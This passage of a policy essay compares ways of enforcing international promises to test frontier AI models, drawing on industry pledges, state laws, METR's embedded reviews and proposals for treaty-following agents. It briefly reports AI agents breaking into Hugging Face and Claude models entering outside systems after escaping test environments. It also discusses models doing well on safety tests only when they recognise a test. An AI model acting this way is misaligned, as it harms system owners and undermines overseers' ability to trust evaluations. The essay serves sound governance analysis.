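| Statute | The text of the law | The office's definition of "advanced" and a list of the eight exempt models |
| Application | Twelve certificates | The time, staff and access for each test, and any requests that developers refused |
| Result | No failures | Repeat tests of a sample by another laboratory, and reports of harm after release |

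One week is a realistic estimate of how long outside testers get with a model before its release. The blogger miclchen records in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that the biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and that Britain's AI Security Institute received Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. A short outside test may be enough if it only checks the developer's own careful work, but the testers then need to see that work.

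More time with the finished model would not address every risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. It gives the example of OpenAI's own agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. Apollo does this kind of evaluation for a living, so it has an interest in wider access, but the example supports its argument. If a law required tests only before public release, a model could cause harm before anyone had to test it.

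### Promises already made

No government has made a rival a binding promise to test AI models. The closest commitments are a set of company pledges, an international declaration and three American state laws.

| Commitment | Who makes or owes it | Legally binding? | Main duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies | No | Internal controls, checked by an outside auditor | First deadlines on 31 December |
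| Paris Call | National governments and companies | No | Common evaluation methods and some outside testing | One month old, with no deadlines |
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | Yes | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | AI developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Yes | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
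| Illinois's SB 315 | Large AI developers | Yes | Annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

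The accord originally had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A company could therefore meet every deadline without a completed audit, much as a TRIPS member could pass a counterfeiting law and bring no cases under it.

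The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, does involve national governments. In the text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the AI developers taking part promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that had never admitted an outside tester could say that refusing one was consistent with its existing practices. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards, but each country's own authorities set or recognise those standards.

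Accounts of who signed differ. The Dutch government lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies. China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States, although its Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. This fits its stated policy, since the United States rejected global governance of AI in a speech in February (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

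The two rivals both attended that month's meetings of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. A Chinese official said its members had reached an important consensus on AI but did not say what they had agreed to, according to Stan (2026), in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*. Without published terms, nobody can judge whether the members are complying.

The American state laws bind companies, not countries. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the New York and California rules, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois audit requirement the first of its kind in any American state. Only California's law has been in force long enough to have any record, and it has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to say much about how officials apply it. New York's maximum fine for a first violation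 is $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue. If the enforcement theory is right, a fine that small would change little unless customers or investors also reacted.

### What outside evaluators saw and what they could publish

Late in 2026, two companies gave outsiders a closer look at their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, was commercially sensitive. The METR team would see that material and publish its conclusions.

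METR first used this access to examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

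Through this access, the public still learned something it could not have learned otherwise. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version gave a central estimate just under two but called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it did not reveal how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

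By contrast, Anthropic did not veto or redact a lighter review, though it could have. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Two reviews of one company cannot establish a pattern, but an evaluator with more access also has more information it could disclose.

The terms have improved in one respect. Companies could withdraw from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* at any point, and METR explicitly noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. By November, METR could disclose whether the company had redacted anything.

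OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access, but the pilot that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months, with limits on what they can see. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

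Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. A government that had made both an ambitious promise and a modest one could likewise report only on the modest one.

### Why a rival would withhold more

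Anthropic kept its evidence from the public, and so from its competitors, but showed it to METR. Anthropic had chosen METR, which does not build competing models, and could check the text before publication. A government that admitted testers from a rival country would have none of those protections. It could not redact what a foreign tester had already seen, so it would probably restrict what the tester saw. The other side might then receive neither the evidence nor a verdict based on it.

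Test results would also be more sensitive between rival states than between companies. From a test of hacking ability, a rival might learn which kinds of system a model can break into, and so which of its own systems are at risk and need repair. A poor score would reveal a weakness. Details of training could help the rival build a stronger model. Anthropic worried about the same harm, but between states it would also have military consequences.

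Some testing methods would reduce the problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It also describes a confidential biosecurity test whose secure computation took just over a minute. If software also hid the model from the tester, each side could learn the score and little else. But the score alone would not prove that the developer had supplied the model it actually uses.

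### Reading laws and testing models

A committee like the TRIPS Council could examine testing laws and would probably catch missing duties and odd definitions, but only if governments published their rules. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the confidential, voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews advanced AI systems. A foreign committee could not review such a framework unless the US government disclosed it.

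A testing regime would also need common methods, access to the models and a duty to act on the results. TRIPS offers little guidance on any of these.

Methods for testing whether an AI might escape human control barely exist. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification and auditing is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about safety that anyone could clearly prove false. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safe or only taught it to do well on safety tests. Cotra's doubts apply less to narrower questions, such as whether a model can write a working attack program, because a tester can run the program and see whether it works.

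The signatories of the Paris Call promise a common evaluation framework and publication of non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which would help if they deliver it. MINT Research describes a proposal for four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. A treaty could use such levels to specify how deep an audit must go, so that one week with a finished model would not count the same as four months inside a company.

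The duty to act on test results is the weakest part of the existing commitments. The White House Accord says companies should fix the problems that their teams and auditors identify. The Paris Call commits the developers who signed it to building mechanisms for shutting models down. Neither document specifies a test result that would stop a release, so a developer could give testers access, publish their findings and release the model anyway.

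### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Software might enforce part of a treaty without inspectors. An agent of the kind that *Treaty-Following AI* proposes might, for example, refuse to approve a model's release without a valid test certificate. Such an agent would act before a breach, not years afterwards as a tribunal does. Rivals might also accept checks on how an agent was built more readily than constant monitoring of how they used it.

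*Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that its proposal depends on solving open technical and legal problems. The proposal applies to agents that governments deploy, not to those of private companies, which develop most of the models that an evaluation commitment would cover. The agent would also have to interpret the treaty, and the paper suggests that it could use the ordinary international rules for reading treaties, or special rules backed by an arbitral body. But governments that left "serious help" undefined to reach agreement might not want software to define it.

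Reliability is a harder problem. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments. Before relying on a treaty-following agent, a rival would need evidence that it obeyed the treaty under pressure and not only when it recognised a test. Evaluators cannot yet test this well, so treaty-following agents could not help to enforce promises to test models until testing itself improved. A government could also give the forbidden task to an ordinary agent, or to people. Treaty-following agents might be useful for routine approvals and record-keeping, but they could not replace inspections.

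### Where each theory expects the gaps

The following predictions are inferences from the TRIPS record and from a few months of voluntary commitments by companies.

Governments would test models most carefully where a failure would reduce their trade. They would thoroughly test a model sold abroad if importing countries could refuse it. A model used only inside a military laboratory has no foreign customers, so the threat of lost sales would not give its government a reason to test it thoroughly.

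If the management explanation is right, many early failures would come from a shortage of qualified testers and from honest disagreement about methods. Anthropic and OpenAI both turned to METR, which is consistent with such a shortage, though they may simply have wanted a well-known evaluator. Shared methods and joint training should then improve compliance. If a rich country's tests were still superficial after several years of help, this explanation would become hard to believe.

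**Domestic interests.** Leading companies would accept testing more readily than disclosure, because a good test result helps sell a model, while the evidence behind it may help a competitor. Security services would also favor secrecy. A visible accident could create public pressure for disclosure.

Governments would probably keep a promise to test models better than they have kept their TRIPS promise to police counterfeits, because they have their own reasons to learn whether a model could help terrorists attack their citizens. Compliance would be worse when the test results were inconvenient. A government that found a dangerous flaw in its country's best model, just as a rival country was about to overtake it, would be tempted to let the company release the model with a minor repair.

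### Wording that would expose light testing

Negotiators could make superficial compliance easier to spot by replacing broad duties with ones that outsiders can count. The numbers below are only examples.

| Broad wording | Wording that is easier to check |
|---|---|
| Test advanced models | Publish a list of all new models above a stated size, including exempt ones, with the reason for each exemption |
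| Allow independent evaluation where appropriate | Give a tester whom the developer did not choose at least thirty working days, including access to versions in internal use |
| Share the results | Report within thirty days, in a common format, with the staff time spent, the access refused and the amount of evidence redacted |
| Address serious risks | Block release after a failed test until a second laboratory confirms the repair, and notify the other parties of any exception within seven days |

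The third rule would turn METR's right to disclose redactions into a treaty duty. A government could still keep its secrets, but the other parties could see whether it had withheld 5 percent of the evidence or 80 percent, and ask why.

Governments may do only enough to meet a numerical target, as Fukunaga warned about piracy rates. A tester could, for example, spend the required thirty days on easy questions. To check for this, the parties could occasionally give each national laboratory a model with a known dangerous ability, without saying which model it was, and see whether the laboratory found the ability. Both rivals would have to agree on who prepared that model and kept it secure.
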